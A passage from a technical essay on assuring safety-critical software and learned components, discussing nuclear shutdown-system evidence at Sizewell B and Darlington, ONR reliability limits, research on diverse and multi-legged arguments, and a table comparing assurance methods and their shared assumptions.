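The whole exercise took about 250 person-years for 100,000 lines, or roughly 200 times the median effort per line that Porter and colleagues measured at Lucent. Welbourne does not say how many faults the work found. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), an official study group recommended that the organisations involved record their experience in detail while memories were fresh. Sizewell B is good evidence that two kinds of evidence can satisfy a demanding regulator, but it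 is hard to tell which faults the second kind found that the first had missed.

Darlington is a better example of how much combining evidence can add numerically. Welbourne reports that Darlington's engineers demonstrated about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. If the simulations matched real use and none failed, they support a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence. The claimed failure rate for each of the two shutdown systems was about 1 in 10,000, so the laborious reading of the code had to justify the remaining factor of three.

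The two systems were also claimed to be independent, which would give one joint failure in 100 million demands. Littlewood and colleagues call such extremely high reliability claims "not believable" when they depend on complete independence between software systems. ONR still treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the limit for a single computer-based safety system. Where the most important safety functions need several different systems and one uses a computer, another should not. ONR also warns inspectors about developers who add up small credits for several weak systems, and says that these systems together should normally count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

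The developer of a learned component could use training records to provide much of the evidence for production excellence. An independent team could check the data and repeat the tests, but it could not carry out the searching analysis of the finished product that ONR expects. That analysis accounted for much of the work at Sizewell B.

### When more evidence lowers confidence

A second line of evidence is most useful when it addresses a doubt that the first cannot remove. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers a program that has passed 4,603 tests, enough for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the tests represent real use, the doubt about the claim may be as high as 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce it only to 1%, because they don't address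 whether the tests represent real use.

Two independent lines of evidence that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%. Some methods of calculating confidence make it easy to assume independence. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes one in which the user states how much each item of evidence adds to belief in a claim. Two items that each justify 90% belief then give 99%, unless the user also includes the assumptions they share.

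Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied what happens when the assumptions are related. In their model, a program passes a long series of tests, and engineers prove that it matches its specification. The test oracle may be wrong, in which case every test passes, and the specification may be wrong, in which case the proof always succeeds. Both mistakes may come from the same misunderstanding of the requirement.

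In one example, the assessor is 80% sure that the specification is correct. The tests and the proof together leave a 0.02% doubt about the claim if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but a 9.8% doubt if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is.

With other starting beliefs, the second line helped, added almost nothing or did harm:

| Example | Confidence from tests alone | Confidence from the proof alone | Confidence from both |
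|---|---|---|---|
| Each line helps the other | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Tests add almost nothing to the proof | 70.76% | 67.02% | 67.03% |
| The proof undermines the tests | 99.96% | 96.6% | 96.7% |

In the last example, the assessor begins almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks the program has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. The proof would therefore be unlikely to succeed if the specification were right, but certain to succeed if it were wrong. So when the proof succeeds, the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 0.03% to almost 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and the tests lose much of their value.

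The same reasoning could apply to the runway camera. If the network matched the surveyed position to the centimetre on every test landing, a sensible reviewer would suspect that the answers had leaked into the images.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these starting beliefs look unrealistic, and that their results may partly stem from the pessimistic assumption that a wrong specification lets every program pass. They do not know how often a second line of evidence does harm in practice, and they found no example in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence. The more practical warning is that extensive evidence can still add very little. How much it adds depends on assumptions that reviewers can look for before anyone pays for the work.

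### The substitutes side by side

The last column of this table gives the assumption that most often links each substitute to the others:

| Substitute | What it observes | Strongest claim it has supported | Measured reliability | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured argument and training records | The reasoning, the data and the training process | That development was sound; no failure rate | None | People have listed the hazards and conditions fully |
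| Statistical testing | Results on a sample of real use | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | A bad component passes 1% or 5% of the time, if the test is valid | The cases match real use and the oracle is right |
| Independent replication | Whether a second test or version agrees | About 1 failure in 25,000 for three programs that vote | Pairs of programs failed together ten times as often as independence predicts | The two parties do not share data or misunderstandings |
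| Adversarial review | Failures that reviewers look for | That flaws of a known kind are unlikely | From 0% to 96% of planted flaws found | Reviewers are looking for the right kind of flaw |
| Proof checkers and network verifiers | Every case within a written statement | That a collision-avoidance network obeys certain rules | No error rate, but several known false proofs | The statement describes what people need |
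| Interpretability | Activity inside the network | Supporting evidence only | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | The explained cases resemble the others |
| AI reviewers | Code, data and arguments | None without other checks | 30% of faulty programs flagged, and 16% of sound ones | The specification settles the right answer |
| Guards | The system's condition while it runs | About 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a conventional protection system | Testable for the guard alone, but hardly for small overlaps with the component | The guard's sensors, map and limits are right |

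Several of these substitutes could miss the misplaced runway in the survey. The acceptance test, a rerun of it, a second network trained on the same survey and a guard that uses the survey's map would all share the error. A reviewer could count their matching results as four separate reasons for confidence, but measuring the runway again would be better evidence than a fifth check based on the same survey.
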